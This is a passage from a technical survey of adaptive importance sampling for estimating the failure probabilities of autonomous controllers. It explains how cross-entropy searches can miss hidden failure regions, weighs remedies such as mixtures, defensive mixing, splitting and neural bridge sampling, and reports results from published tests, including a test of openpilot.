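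This theorem assumes a bad sampler. The cross-entropy method might avoid producing one, but according to the paper, this requires a family of distributions that is flexible enough and repeated refits that converge to the right parameters. Guaranteeing both is hard for a closed system.

Even if we knew the true variance, a huge value would not show that the search had missed an important region. If the lower region started at −5 instead of −3.5, missing it would make the estimate only 1% too low, but the true relative error would be even larger, about 3.6 million.

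Such errors are hard to spot in a real test because nobody knows the right answer. In the car-following test, the standard Intelligent Driver Model controlled the tested car, and naive Monte Carlo produced no crashes. The cross-entropy method gave stable estimates with a single bell curve, but higher ones with a mixture of 64 bell curves. Arief and colleagues concluded that the single-curve estimates were too low, since the mixture has no guarantee against underestimation either. Their conclusion seems likely, but the evidence is indirect.

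### How many runs would have been enough?

The variance is a poor guide to the number of runs an estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, propose a better one. They show that in many settings the necessary and sufficient number is roughly

n ≈ exp(D)

where D is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from q* that the cross-entropy method minimises when it refits.

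If only the upper region is counted, the final bell curve in the example has D = 1.4 and needs about 4 runs, so 1,000 are plenty. If the lower region is included, D is 29.0 and the curve needs about 4 trillion runs. The base distribution has D = ln(1/p) = 8.2 and needs about 3,800. The search was meant to reduce D, the divergence from q*, but raised it from 8.2 to 29.0, and its results would not show the increase.

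Even 4 trillion runs would have only about a 2% chance of containing a failure from the lower region. The rule can fail like this because it assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is similar for most failures, and here it differs enormously between the two regions. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that does not need this assumption. Suppose a failure is drawn as it would occur in real use, and its likelihood ratio is divided by p. The estimate is reliable in the limit if and only if the resulting number becomes negligible compared with n. In the example, 88% of failures lie in the lower region, where this number is at least 78 trillion, so the tester would need far more runs than that.

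The tester can't use either result as a test, because both require knowing where the failures are. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this problem with their formula.

### Why the usual checks stay silent

Testers therefore rely on checks that they can calculate from the runs. The most common is the sample variance, but Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check can pass much too early. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs at which the variance will probably fall below that tolerance, whatever the problem, and a difficult problem can need far more runs than that. The proof matters more in principle than in practice, because its bound on the number of runs is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. But they also show the check failing on an ordinary problem with 100 biased coins, where the estimated error stayed fairly small for up to a million draws and wrongly indicated that the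 estimate was accurate.

Another common check, the effective sample size, doesn't reveal the missed lower region either. It is calculated as (Σw)² / Σw² and converts unequally weighted runs into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones. For the 590 failures in the example it is about 180, which is high enough to raise no concern. Including the passing runs lowers it to only a handful, but it would be just as low if the lower region did not exist and the estimate were correct.

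Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate if that average is below, say, 1%. For the failing runs in the example, this average is 1.1% with 1,000 final runs and about 0.5% with 2,000. The larger sample passes, even though its estimate is still eight times too low.

They give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the sampler picks one of a million points at random, and the target distribution gives one of those points half of its probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss the special point. The weights will then all be about 1/2, so none will stand out, and the estimate of the total probability will be about 0.5 instead of 1. Any check based only on the sampled weights has this problem, because a region with no runs contributes no weights.

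### What a search without failures shows

Sometimes the search finds no failures at all. What the tester can conclude then depends on where the runs came from.

Take n independent runs from the base distribution. If the failure probability is p, they all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. The tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, since any larger value would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 2,000 truck runs without a collision therefore support a failure probability of at most 0.15%, or 1 in 670, under the noise model used. Supporting 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure, which is 163 days of simulation at 47 seconds per run. If the tester changes the controller along the way, the count starts again.

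This bound is weak, but it holds for any number of parameters and failure regions and doesn't depend on the safety score.

For adaptive runs, the same calculation bounds r, the probability that a run from the sampler fails, rather than p. All n runs pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so if they do, the tester learns that r is at most 3/n. Bounding p also requires a limit on the likelihood ratios. If no ratio can exceed W, then p is at most W × r, and hence at most 3W/n. But a bell curve centred at 4.23 has no such limit, because the ratios keep growing as x becomes more negative.

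Suppose the controller in the example always recovers at the last moment on the upper side, so the score levels off at 0.1 and the only failures are at x ≤ −3.5. The search still moves to the upper side and stays there, and 79% of the time it finds no failures in 50 batches, or 50,000 runs. A tester who then applied the 3/n rule would claim a failure probability of at most 6 in 100,000, when the true probability is 23 in 100,000. The rule is meant to give a wrong bound at most 5% of the time, but here it would do so 79% of the time. With 50,000 naive runs, the tester would expect about 12 failures, and only about one in 110,000 such sets of runs would contain none.

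If the search finds no failures, the 1,000 runs in the first batch still support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, because they were drawn from the base distribution. The other 49 batches do not tighten this bound, because they could all have missed a failure region far from where they sampled. If the search started from another distribution, as the optimisation form usually does, the first batch bounds the failure rate only under that distribution.

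Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows as sampling continues without a failure, and that testers deem the system safe after "adequate exploration" finds none. With random runs, 3/n measures that confidence. After an adaptive search, the tester has to judge whether the exploration was adequate, which depends on the score. If low scores usually lead to failures, a long search that finds none is good evidence that no failure of that kind is nearby. It is much weaker evidence against failures that occur without warning.

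### Errors that more runs cannot remove

The 3/n bound applies only to the simulated controller under the assumed base distribution. According to Corso and colleagues, testers construct that distribution from expert knowledge or from data. Both are likely to be least reliable for the rare conditions that matter most here. In the two-region example, if the true standard deviation of x is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is 87 in 100,000 instead of 26, more than three times as high. Running more simulations with a standard deviation of 1 would not correct this error, because they would only estimate the 26 in 100,000 more precisely.

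The simulator adds its own errors. Every real failure belongs to one of two groups, those that the simulator would reproduce and those that it would wrongly show as passes. Therefore

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + chance of a real failure that the simulator shows as a pass

Ten million random runs without a failure bound the first term on the right at 3 in 10 million. If 1 in 10,000 real runs fails where the simulated run passes, the second term is more than 300 times larger, and running more simulations will not reduce it. Estimating the second term requires comparing simulated runs with real ones, which takes many real tests if such mismatches are rare.

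## Which changes to the method reduce the risk of missing failures?

A different sampler can help when the current one has too few peaks, when a batch is unlucky, or when the search narrows too early. It cannot correct a wrong simulator or vary a condition that the tester left out. The changes below keep the cross-entropy refit. For most of them, the useful test is the example with two failure regions, x ≥ 4 and x ≤ −3.5, where the score does not guide the search toward the lower region and the standard search usually misses it.

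### More than one peak

A mixture is a weighted sum of simpler distributions, called components:

q(x; θ) = π₁q₁(x) + π₂q₂(x) + … + π_K q_K(x)

The shares π₁ to π_K add up to 1, and each component can be a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The refit no longer has a closed form, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. Testers instead use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

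1. For each selected run i and component k, compute r_ik = π_k q_k(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ; θ), the probability that component k produced the run.
2. Refit each component to all selected runs, counting run i with weight wᵢr_ik. The new share is π_k = Σ wᵢr_ik / Σ wᵢ, and the new mean is μ_k = Σ wᵢr_ik xᵢ / Σ wᵢr_ik.

The steps repeat until the fit stops improving. They reuse the same batch, so they need no extra simulations.

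If the score did fall towards both failure regions, two components of variance 1 would keep both, whereas a single bell curve would keep only one. The first refit would put the two peaks near −1.9 and 2.3. Two refits later they would be near −3.75 and 4.23, with shares of 88% and 12%. A final 1,000 runs would then estimate the full failure probability, 26.4 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 6%.

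With the original score, both peaks usually end up on the upper side, because each new mean is a weighted average of the selected runs, so it cannot lie outside their range.

A mixture can make better use of a single elite run from the lower region, though. If one of the 100 elite runs comes from there, a component can fit it with a weight of 1%, and about ten of the next 1,000 runs will come from that component. This depends on where the components start, because expectation-maximisation only finds a local optimum. The tester also needs to set a minimum variance, since a component fitted to a single run would otherwise shrink to zero width.

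### How many components?

A mixture with too few components leaves failure regions uncovered, but each extra component adds numbers to fit. With 20 simulation parameters, two Gaussians with full covariance matrices require fitting 461 numbers, including their weights, which is far more than 100 elite runs can determine.

*Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) chooses the number of components with an information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. The criterion depends only on the runs already made, so it cannot show that a component is needed in a region that no run has reached.

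### Using every run in the batch

The standard refit ignores 90% of the batch when the elite fraction is 0.1. The improved cross-entropy method, which Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub published in 2019, replaces the pass-or-fail indicator by a smooth function:

1{f(x) ≤ γ} becomes Φ((γ − f(x)) / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and s is a smoothing width. With s = 2, a run that scores 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.48 of a failure, and one that scores 3 above it counts as 0.07. With s = 0.5, the first counts as 0.42 and the second as almost nothing. As s shrinks, the function approaches the original indicator, so reducing s replaces lowering the threshold.

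After each batch, the tester multiplies these values by the likelihood ratios to get the weights for the refit, choosing s so that the weights' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean) is close to a set target. With a target of 4, every run contributes to the refit but most contribute very little, so 1,000 weighted runs are worth about 1,000 / (1 + 4²), or 59, equally weighted ones.

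To decide when to stop, the tester divides the true indicator by the smooth one for each run and computes the coefficient of variation of these ratios. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (2022) stops the search when this coefficient falls below a tolerance, or after 50 batches. To meet a tolerance of 1.5, at least 31% of the runs must fail. The search in the two-region example would pass this test with 59% of its runs failing in the upper region and none in the lower.

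The improved method makes the refit less dependent on which runs fall just inside the elite cut-off, but it still relies on the score. In the example, s is a little over 1 after the first batch, so a run that just misses the lower region has almost no influence. A run that lands in the lower region carries roughly a tenth of the total weight, compared with a hundredth under the elite cut-off. A single bell curve would still average the two regions and lose the lower one, so the improved method is most useful with a mixture.

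### Heavy tails and automatic pruning

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis) extends the improved method with a sampler that starts with heavy tails and a rule that deletes unneeded components.

The parameters must first be standard normal, which a transformation can usually arrange. The sampler then describes each run by its direction from the origin and its distance. Each component has a preferred direction and two distributions for the distance. The density of the first falls off quickly, as a bell curve's does. The second is heavy-tailed, so its density falls only like a power of the distance, and very distant runs remain fairly common. The search goes as follows:

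1. Start with 20 components and draw all distances from the heavy-tailed distributions.
2. Simulate a batch and apply the stopping test, except on batches drawn entirely from the heavy-tailed part.
3. If the test fails, choose a smaller smoothing width s, as in the improved method.
4. Refit the light-tailed components by expectation-maximisation, with a penalty that deletes weak components.
5. Move each heavy-tailed peak to the average distance of its refitted light-tailed partner.
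6. Reduce the heavy-tailed share as s shrinks, and go back to step 2.
7. Once the test passes, estimate the failure probability from the last batch.

The penalty in step 4 changes each share according to

new π_k = fitted π_k + β × old π_k × (ln old π_k − Σⱼ old πⱼ ln old πⱼ)

The last term is an average of the logarithms, so large shares grow and small shares shrink. For example, if three components have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the ordinary fit would leave them unchanged, setting β = 1 changes the shares to 83%, 21% and −4%. The search then deletes the third component and rescales the others. It starts with β = 1 and then adjusts β so that at least one component remains.

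Because the rule uses only shares, it could also delete a component that covers a real but improbable failure region. Deleting it would hardly affect the estimated failure probability, but a developer looking for bugs might want to know about the region.

The heavy-tailed start makes the search more likely to sample the hidden region early. In the two-region example, if the light-tailed part starts out equal to the base distribution, these rules put about 3.7% of the first batch in the lower region, or about 37 of 1,000 runs. The base distribution would put one run there in about every four batches.

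Gao and Karniadakis compared their method with the improved method on five problems, using 1,000 runs per iteration and 50 repeats. The table shows results for the hardest setting of each problem. "Error" is the error of the average estimate, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean.

| Problem | Safe method: error, spread, iterations | Improved method, fewer components | Improved method, more components |
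|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions, 2 parameters | 1.5%, 9%, 3.3 | 3.7%, 12%, 7.5 (two components) | 58%, 100%, 11.7 (four) |
| Three failure regions, 2 parameters | 8.4%, 15%, 2.2 | 24%, 7%, 3.7 (three) | 31%, 32%, 5.0 (six) |
| Two opposite regions, 2 parameters | 0.01%, 6%, 3.9 | 23%, 32%, 6.4 (two) | 24%, 33%, 6.3 (five) |
| Shaken oscillator, 10 parameters | 0.008%, 16%, 5.5 | 2.8%, 18%, 8.1 (one) | 9.9%, 40%, 7.2 (three) |
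| Heat conduction, 10 parameters | 0.6%, 4%, about 3 | 1.3%, 4%, 3.3 (one) | 9.2%, 30%, 4.7 (three) |

The safe method was more accurate than the improved method in every row and needed fewer iterations. The smallest errors are partly luck, since the average of 50 estimates with a spread of 6% is still uncertain by about 0.8%. The two methods were closer on easier settings, where the improved method was sometimes slightly better.

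Adding components made the improved method worse on all five problems, even on the one with four failure regions, where four components would seem natural. Gao and Karniadakis suspect that the weights became too unequal.

The three-region problem is the most relevant here because its third region is easy to overlook. With three components, the improved method's estimates agreed with one another to within about 7% but were off by 24% on average. Getting the same answer from repeated searches is therefore weak evidence that they found every failure region. The safe method's 8.4% error is about four times the uncertainty of the average, which is too large to be chance, so the method probably still undercounted the third region.

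Gao and Karniadakis did not test the heavy tails and the pruning separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They also did not test a controller. Their two physical problems are a spring-like system under random shaking and a plate with uneven conductivity. The responses of both are probably much smoother than a driving policy's.

The method worked with between 2 and 20 parameters, using 2,000 runs per iteration. Gao and Karniadakis expect heavy tails to help little with many more parameters, because nearly all standard normal runs then lie at about the same distance from the origin, and a heavy tail mostly produces runs that are too far out. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) tried the safe method on a problem with 40 parameters, and it estimated a failure probability of 3.15 × 10⁻⁵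 as 9 × 10⁻²⁴. They used someone else's implementation and were testing a rival method, so the code may be partly responsible, but an error this large is still a serious concern.

### Mixing in the base distribution

A simpler safeguard is to draw a fixed share λ of every batch from the base distribution:

q_mix(x) = λp₀(x) + (1 − λ)q(x)

Hesterberg called this a defensive mixture in 1995. Because q_mix is always at least λp₀, the likelihood ratio p₀/q_mix cannot exceed 1/λ. If p₀ has a 10% share of the mixture, the limit is 10. In the two-region example, the standard sampler could produce a ratio of 43 billion.

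The limit guarantees that the estimate has finite variance and is roughly no worse than naive Monte Carlo with a tenth as many runs. The relative error increases only slightly if the adapted part is already good. With only the upper region, it would be 7.1% instead of 6.7% for 1,000 final runs.

Even with a bounded ratio, the search can still miss the hidden lower region. That region has a base probability of 2.33 in 10,000, so if 10% of runs are drawn from the base distribution, each run reaches it with probability 2.33 in 100,000. A 95% chance of reaching it at least once takes about 129,000 runs (3.00 / 0.0000233), or 70 days at 47 seconds per run. Naive Monte Carlo needs only a tenth as many runs, because it draws all of them from the base distribution.

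With 1,000 final runs, the chance of reaching the lower region is 2.3%. In the other 97.7% of cases, the estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000, as before. If one run does land there, its weight of nearly 10 adds about 0.01 to the estimate, making it almost 40 times too high, but this error at least alerts the tester.

The mixed-in runs can also redirect the search. If one of them reaches the lower region in the second batch, its weight of nearly 10 will far exceed the other elite runs' combined weight of about 1.4. A single bell curve would then move to the lower region and leave the upper one, whereas a mixture of bell curves could cover both.

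Lorek and colleagues tested defensive mixing on a two-parameter problem with two circular failure regions and a failure probability of 4.8 in a million. With 100,000 final runs, the estimates had a spread of 7.5% for a 10% share and 9.8% for a 50% share, compared with 1.8% for a similar sampler without the mixed-in runs. This increase in spread is much larger than the calculation above suggests. However, Lorek and colleagues also used the mixture during fitting, and fitted it by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps the two densities, so their figures are only a rough guide to what would happen with cross-entropy.

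The sampler without the mixed-in runs instead used a minimum spread for each component as a safeguard. Lorek and colleagues prove that the estimate from a mixture has finite variance if every component's variance exceeds half the base distribution's variance in every direction.

Finite variance can still be far too large. One test applied the floor to a full cross-entropy search with 100 parameters, where failure depended only on their sum. The true probability of failure was 2.3 in 10,000, but with 16 components and 100,000 final runs, 20 estimates from the same fitted sampler ranged from 2 in a billion to 7.8 in 10,000.

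### Replacing some simulations with a model

Larger batches are less likely to miss failures by chance, but they may take too long to run on a slow simulator. In *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*, Moss (2020) enlarges the batch with a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the score fitted to completed simulator runs. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for any point and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction.

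After each batch, the surrogate method refits the sampling distribution to three groups of points:

- the real elite runs;
- the best points from a sample ten times as large as the batch, scored by the model;
- the best point from a short cross-entropy search around each real elite run, also scored by the model.

A second variant fits a mixture to these points, with one component starting at each real elite run. Moss tested both on a formula he called "sierra", which has two parameters, many local minima and one lowest point. Each method had the same number of real evaluations, and the table gives the average distance from the best point found to the true minimum over 50 repeats:

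| Test | Real evaluations | Standard method | Surrogate | Surrogate with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start centred on the minimum | 100 | 23.5 | 12.2 | 16.9 |
| Start far away, with a wider spread | 100 | 138.9 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Start centred, fewer evaluations | 50 | 43.1 | 17.2 | 22.2 |

In the second test, the standard method's best points were on average farther from the minimum than the centre of the starting distribution, which was about 71 units away. The surrogate method did much better, and the mixture didn't improve on it even though the formula has many minima.

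Moss also tried moving evaluations from later batches to earlier ones, when the sampling distribution is still wide. Equal batches worked best, with an average distance of 8.5 compared with 25 to 31 for the front-loaded schedules, although he had expected front-loading to help.

The surrogate variants took 0.5 to 28 seconds of computing per search, compared with about 0.05 seconds or less for the standard method. That difference is large when the search only evaluates a formula, but small next to the 78 minutes that 100 simulations of the truck planner would take. The results are promising for falsification with few simulations, but they cover only one two-parameter formula and no controller. Moss also did not include random search, so the results don't show whether the standard method was a strong baseline.

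A surrogate cannot reveal the hidden region in the two-region example. Two or three of 10,000 points scored by the model would lie there, but the model would predict a score of about 7.5 for them if no real run had failed nearby. The Gaussian process in Moss's tests also assumes a smooth score, so it is least reliable where a small change in the scenario makes the controller behave very differently. For estimation, the tester still needs real runs at the end, because otherwise an error in the model would become an error in p̂.

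### Starting again elsewhere

A tester can also run the whole search several times, but this uses simulations poorly if every search starts from the base distribution. The first batch reaches the lower region in 21% of searches, so a 95% chance of reaching it at least once takes 13 searches. At 4,000 runs each, that is 52,000 runs, but only the 13,000 in the first batches have a realistic chance of landing there. Drawing 13,000 naive runs would be just as likely to reach the region.

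Starting separate searches from different distributions works better. If one search starts with its mean at −2.5, about 159 of its first 1,000 runs fail in the lower region. That is more than the elite fraction requires, so the threshold reaches γ at once and the refit moves the mean to −3.75. A second search that starts at 2.5 finds the upper region just as easily.

However, the starting point has to be far enough out. With a mean of −2, only about 67 of the first 1,000 runs fail. The remaining 33 elite runs are those with the highest x, because the score falls as x rises. Their likelihood ratios are a few thousand times larger than those of the failures, so the refit moves the mean above zero and the search leaves the lower region. The optimisation form would stay in that region because it doesn't use likelihood ratios.

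The number of starts grows with the number of parameters. Shifting each of 20 parameters up and down in turn takes 40 searches of 4,000 runs each. At 47 seconds per run, those 160,000 runs take 87 days. Even then, no start lies near a failure that requires ten parameters to be slightly unusual at once. A single very wide start needs fewer runs and suits falsification, but it makes the weights in a weighted refit extremely unequal. With 20 parameters and three times the base standard deviation, the average squared likelihood ratio is about 6 million, so one or two runs would carry most of the weight in a batch of 1,000.

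Starting from many points also does not guarantee that the searches end in different places. Lorek and colleagues ran gradient ascent, which repeatedly steps in the direction of increasing danger, from 1,000 random starting points on a formula with three peaks. It reached one peak 499 times, another 501 times and the third never. Unweighted cross-entropy fits using mixtures of 6, 16 and 18 components each put components on all three peaks. Restarting the cross-entropy method might work better than restarting gradient ascent, because the cross-entropy method samples widely before it moves.

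If the searches do end in different regions, the tester must combine them correctly. Suppose one search estimates 3.2 in 100,000 from the upper region and the other 23.3 in 100,000 from the lower. Averaging them gives 13.2, half the true value, because each search misses the other's failures. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes a weighting that avoids this by treating all the runs as draws from one mixture. For two searches with equally many final runs, the weight is

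w(x) = p₀(x) / (½q₁(x) + ½q₂(x))

The pooled estimate is then 26.4 in 100,000. Pooling can also help the search that started at −2 and drifted away, because its first batch contains about 67 failures from the lower region. That is enough to estimate the region's probability with a relative error of about 13%.

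## How do other adaptive samplers search differently?

The changes in the previous section all keep the cross-entropy refit. Other samplers depart from it to different degrees. VerifAI's bandit sampler, for instance, mainly changes how the search divides its runs between exploring and returning to regions where it has already found problems. The methods below replace the fitted distribution or build it from different information.

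### Keeping the dangerous runs themselves

Adaptive multilevel splitting keeps a population of runs, discards the safest ones and replaces them with altered copies of the others. The idea goes back to 1951, when Kahn and Harris applied it to particle transmission. It writes a small failure probability as a product of larger ones. With falling thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > γ,

p = P₀(f ≤ L₁) × P₀(f ≤ L₂ given f ≤ L₁) × … × P₀(f ≤ γ given f ≤ the threshold before it)

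Fifteen factors of one half multiply to about 1 in 33,000, and each half is easy to estimate. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw N runs from the base distribution and sort them by safety score.
2. Set the threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, say half, lies above it, but never set it below γ.
3. Record the share of runs at or below the threshold.
4. Replace every run above the threshold with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
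5. Change each copy slightly, several times. Undo any change that takes the score above the threshold, and accept a change to a less likely scenario only with a probability equal to the ratio of the two base densities.
6. Go back to step 2 until the threshold reaches γ, then multiply the recorded shares.

Step 5 is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. After enough changes, the copies spread over the scenarios below the threshold in the same proportions as in real use, so the estimate needs no likelihood ratios. But every attempted change requires a simulation run. With 1,000 runs in the population and ten changes per copy, each threshold takes 5,000 runs. In the earlier worked example, where failures start at x = 4, splitting would use about 76,000 runs for a relative error of 12% at best, while the cross-entropy method needed 4,000 runs for 6.7%.

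Splitting looks better in the example with a hidden second region at x ≤ −3.5. The first 1,000 runs have only a 21% chance of reaching that region, and splitting misses it if they don't. If a run does reach it, that run scores below every threshold, so it is never discarded, and its copies multiply until they make up about half the population. Splitting's estimate is then about four times too high on average, but the tester has hundreds of failures from the region to examine. A cross-entropy search with a single bell curve would usually lose the region even after a run had reached it.

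Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argue that fitted distributions work poorly with many parameters because likelihood ratios become unstable and failure regions are likely to be scattered. They also cite guarantees that splitting is right on average and that its relative variance grows only with ln(1/p), instead of 1/p as for naive Monte Carlo. The analysis they cite covers an idealised case in which the copies become independent at every threshold. They acknowledge that population size and the quality of the random changes limit which failures the search finds. Splitting also depends on the score, and a misleading score made both it and the cross-entropy method fail on the problem with two circular failure regions.

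### A test of a commercial driving system

Norden and colleagues used splitting to test openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for highways. Openpilot combines neural networks that interpret camera images with a conventional planner. More than 4,500 vehicles had it installed at the time.

The test placed openpilot on a kilometre of simulated highway with five other cars, for at most ten seconds per run. It had 426 scenario parameters: 404 weights in the network that drove the other cars, four weather parameters, and every car's starting position and speed. The safety score was again the minimum time to collision, but it was measured between the cars' outlines, which avoids the earlier highway test's bias towards sideswipes.

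Each of seven searches started with 450 runs, and naive Monte Carlo used the same total number of runs. For failure probabilities below 1 in 1,000, splitting gave more precise estimates, with variance up to ten times lower when the threshold was 0.1 seconds. For more common events, naive Monte Carlo was more efficient.

Splitting produces a set of failures but no distribution from which to draw new ones. Norden and colleagues therefore fitted a normalising flow to the failures and used it for importance sampling. A normalising flow is a neural network that reshapes a bell curve into a more complicated distribution whose density can still be computed. The variance was about a hundred times lower than with naive Monte Carlo, even counting the runs used for splitting. That figure could be misleading if the search missed some failure regions.

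At a threshold of 0.1 seconds, openpilot failed in about 1 in 10,000 runs, or once every 1,250 miles. The failures fell into four groups, which differed in weather (sun or rain) and in the relative speed of the cars. In direct sunlight or heavy rain, the vision system's estimates of the position of the car ahead or the lane boundaries were often uncertain. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used, so real cars might have avoided some of these crashes.

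This was an early test of a complete commercial system, and it shows that splitting can work with hundreds of parameters. Norden and colleagues also argued against the cross-entropy method, but their experiments compared splitting only with naive Monte Carlo.

### Adding gradients and a change of shape

Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds of splitting with a gradual penalty. At each stage the population follows a density proportional to

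p₀(x) × exp(−β × max(f(x) − γ, 0))

When β = 0, this is the base distribution. When β = 1, a run that scores 3 above the failure threshold is weighted at 5% of its base density, and one that scores 0.1 above it at 90%. As β grows, the weight on runs above the threshold approaches zero, leaving only failures.

After each increase in β, the method resamples the population in favour of dangerous runs and then moves every run several times. The moves use two gradients, one pointing towards lower safety scores and the other towards more likely scenarios, so the search spends less time on unhelpful random changes.

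The method then trains a normalising flow that maps the current population to a normal distribution. In the mapped space, long thin failure regions become rounder and easier to move through. Successive populations also overlap more. The method estimates p from the ratios between successive stages, and each ratio is accurate only if the two populations overlap well. A "bridge" distribution between them makes these estimates more stable.

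Sinha and colleagues prove that the number of stages K is about ln p / ln α, where α sets how far β may rise in one stage. The mean squared relative error is at most 2KD/N, where N is the population size and D measures the worst overlap between neighbouring stages, with D = 1 if they are identical. For example, K = 5, D = 2 and N = 1,000 give a root-mean-square relative error of at most 14%. With ten moves per run at each stage, this takes 61,000 simulations, including those needed for the flow.

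The guarantee assumes that the runs have spread over every region in the right proportions, which is true only in the limit of a large population and many moves. The assumption fails if no run reaches a separate failure region. The method can estimate its error from a single search, but that estimate relies on the same assumption, so the estimated error could be small even when the search has missed a region.

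The experiments gave every method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 for a full search. The percentages below are typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated from the published mean squared errors:

| System under test | Failures per 100,000 runs | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling without flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (learned) | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
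| AttentionAgentRacer (learned) | 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer (learned) | 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |
| First rocket design (conventional) | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Second rocket design (conventional) | 24 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |

Splitting worked well for the rockets, which had to land in gusts described by 100 parameters. It hardly helped with the two learned racing controllers and did worse than naive Monte Carlo on the mountain car, where a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill. The mountain car's failure region is so irregular that small random changes explore it badly. These results suggest that a sampler's performance on conventional controllers may not carry over to learned ones, though five systems are too few to establish a general rule.

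The mountain-car controller had passed formal verification for every permitted starting position at zero speed, but it failed when Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed.

The two racing controllers earned nearly equal average rewards, 903 and 899, but one failed catastrophically about two and a half times as often as the other. Neural bridge sampling could distinguish them at the most extreme failures, while naive Monte Carlo could not. Because the racing simulator provides no gradients, Sinha and colleagues estimated them with a Gaussian process fitted to its scores. They did not test the cross-entropy method.

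### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

A controller fails often early in training and rarely later. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used the early failures to predict the later ones. They trained a neural network on records from the controller's training, each giving the starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the controller failed. The network's output g(x) is the predicted probability that the controller fails from starting conditions x.

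To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions from the base distribution, simulates only the one with the highest g(x), and repeats until the controller fails. The predictor takes so little time to evaluate that the simulations account for nearly all the running time.

Estimating the failure probability takes more care because the same starting conditions can end in a pass or a failure. If g(x) is the true chance of failure from start x, the average squared weighted result is ∫ p₀² g / q, which is smallest when q is proportional to p₀√g. Suppose two equally common starts have failure chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The tester should then draw the first ten times as often as the second, although it fails a hundred times as often. To sample from this distribution, the tester draws starts from p₀ and accepts each with probability √g(x). The tester then corrects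 the results by their likelihood ratios.

Transfer works when the controller improves without changing which starts are hardest for it. Suppose the true failure probability is the product of two factors, one for the difficulty of the start and one for the stage of training. Failures of early versions then show how difficult each start is. The network can be wrong about how much the final version has improved, because multiplying every g(x) by the same number changes neither the ranking nor the estimate.

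The predictor is unreliable when the final version of the controller fails in new ways. For example, early versions of a driving controller might crash in sharp bends, and later training might fix this but make the car unstable on long straights. Sampling with the predictor would still favor sharp bends. The resulting failure estimate would usually be too low, because it would depend on very large weights given to the few runs that fail on straights.

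Uesato and colleagues suggest running naive Monte Carlo alongside the predictor-guided search, which at worst doubles the amount of simulation. For the humanoid described below, they also used a predictor that assigns higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike any in its training data. These precautions help, but both the guided search and naive Monte Carlo would probably still miss a rare new kind of failure.

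They tested two kinds of learned controller, with five trained copies of each. One drove a car around tracks described by 12 numbers and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell. These are the median results:

| Task | Car: naive Monte Carlo | Car: predictor | Humanoid: naive Monte Carlo | Humanoid: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
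| Runs to estimate p within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, naive Monte Carlo would need over 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, which is more runs than training took. The predictor's gain is smaller when measured in hours instead of runs. Naive Monte Carlo took 77 hours to find a humanoid failure. The predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train, which made the search about 61 times faster overall.

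These savings depend on the training records being already available. The predictors learned from the last 150,000 training runs for the car and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. A developer has that data, but an outside tester with a closed controller usually does not.

Uesato and colleagues left out the cross-entropy method because their failure signal was pass or fail, which gives the method no guidance before the first failure. That reason holds for the signal they used, but the humanoid counted as fallen when its head dropped below a set height, so its lowest head height could have served as a graded score. Their results do not show how well the cross-entropy method would work with such a score.

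### Disturbances chosen step by step

The methods described so far fix the scenario parameters before the run starts. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the cross-entropy method to disturbances chosen during the run. Its sampler is a neural network that takes the current state as input and outputs a probability distribution for the next disturbance. For example, it can learn to push a pole to the left when the pole already leans left, whereas an ordinary cross-entropy sampler would have to set the timing of that push before the run.

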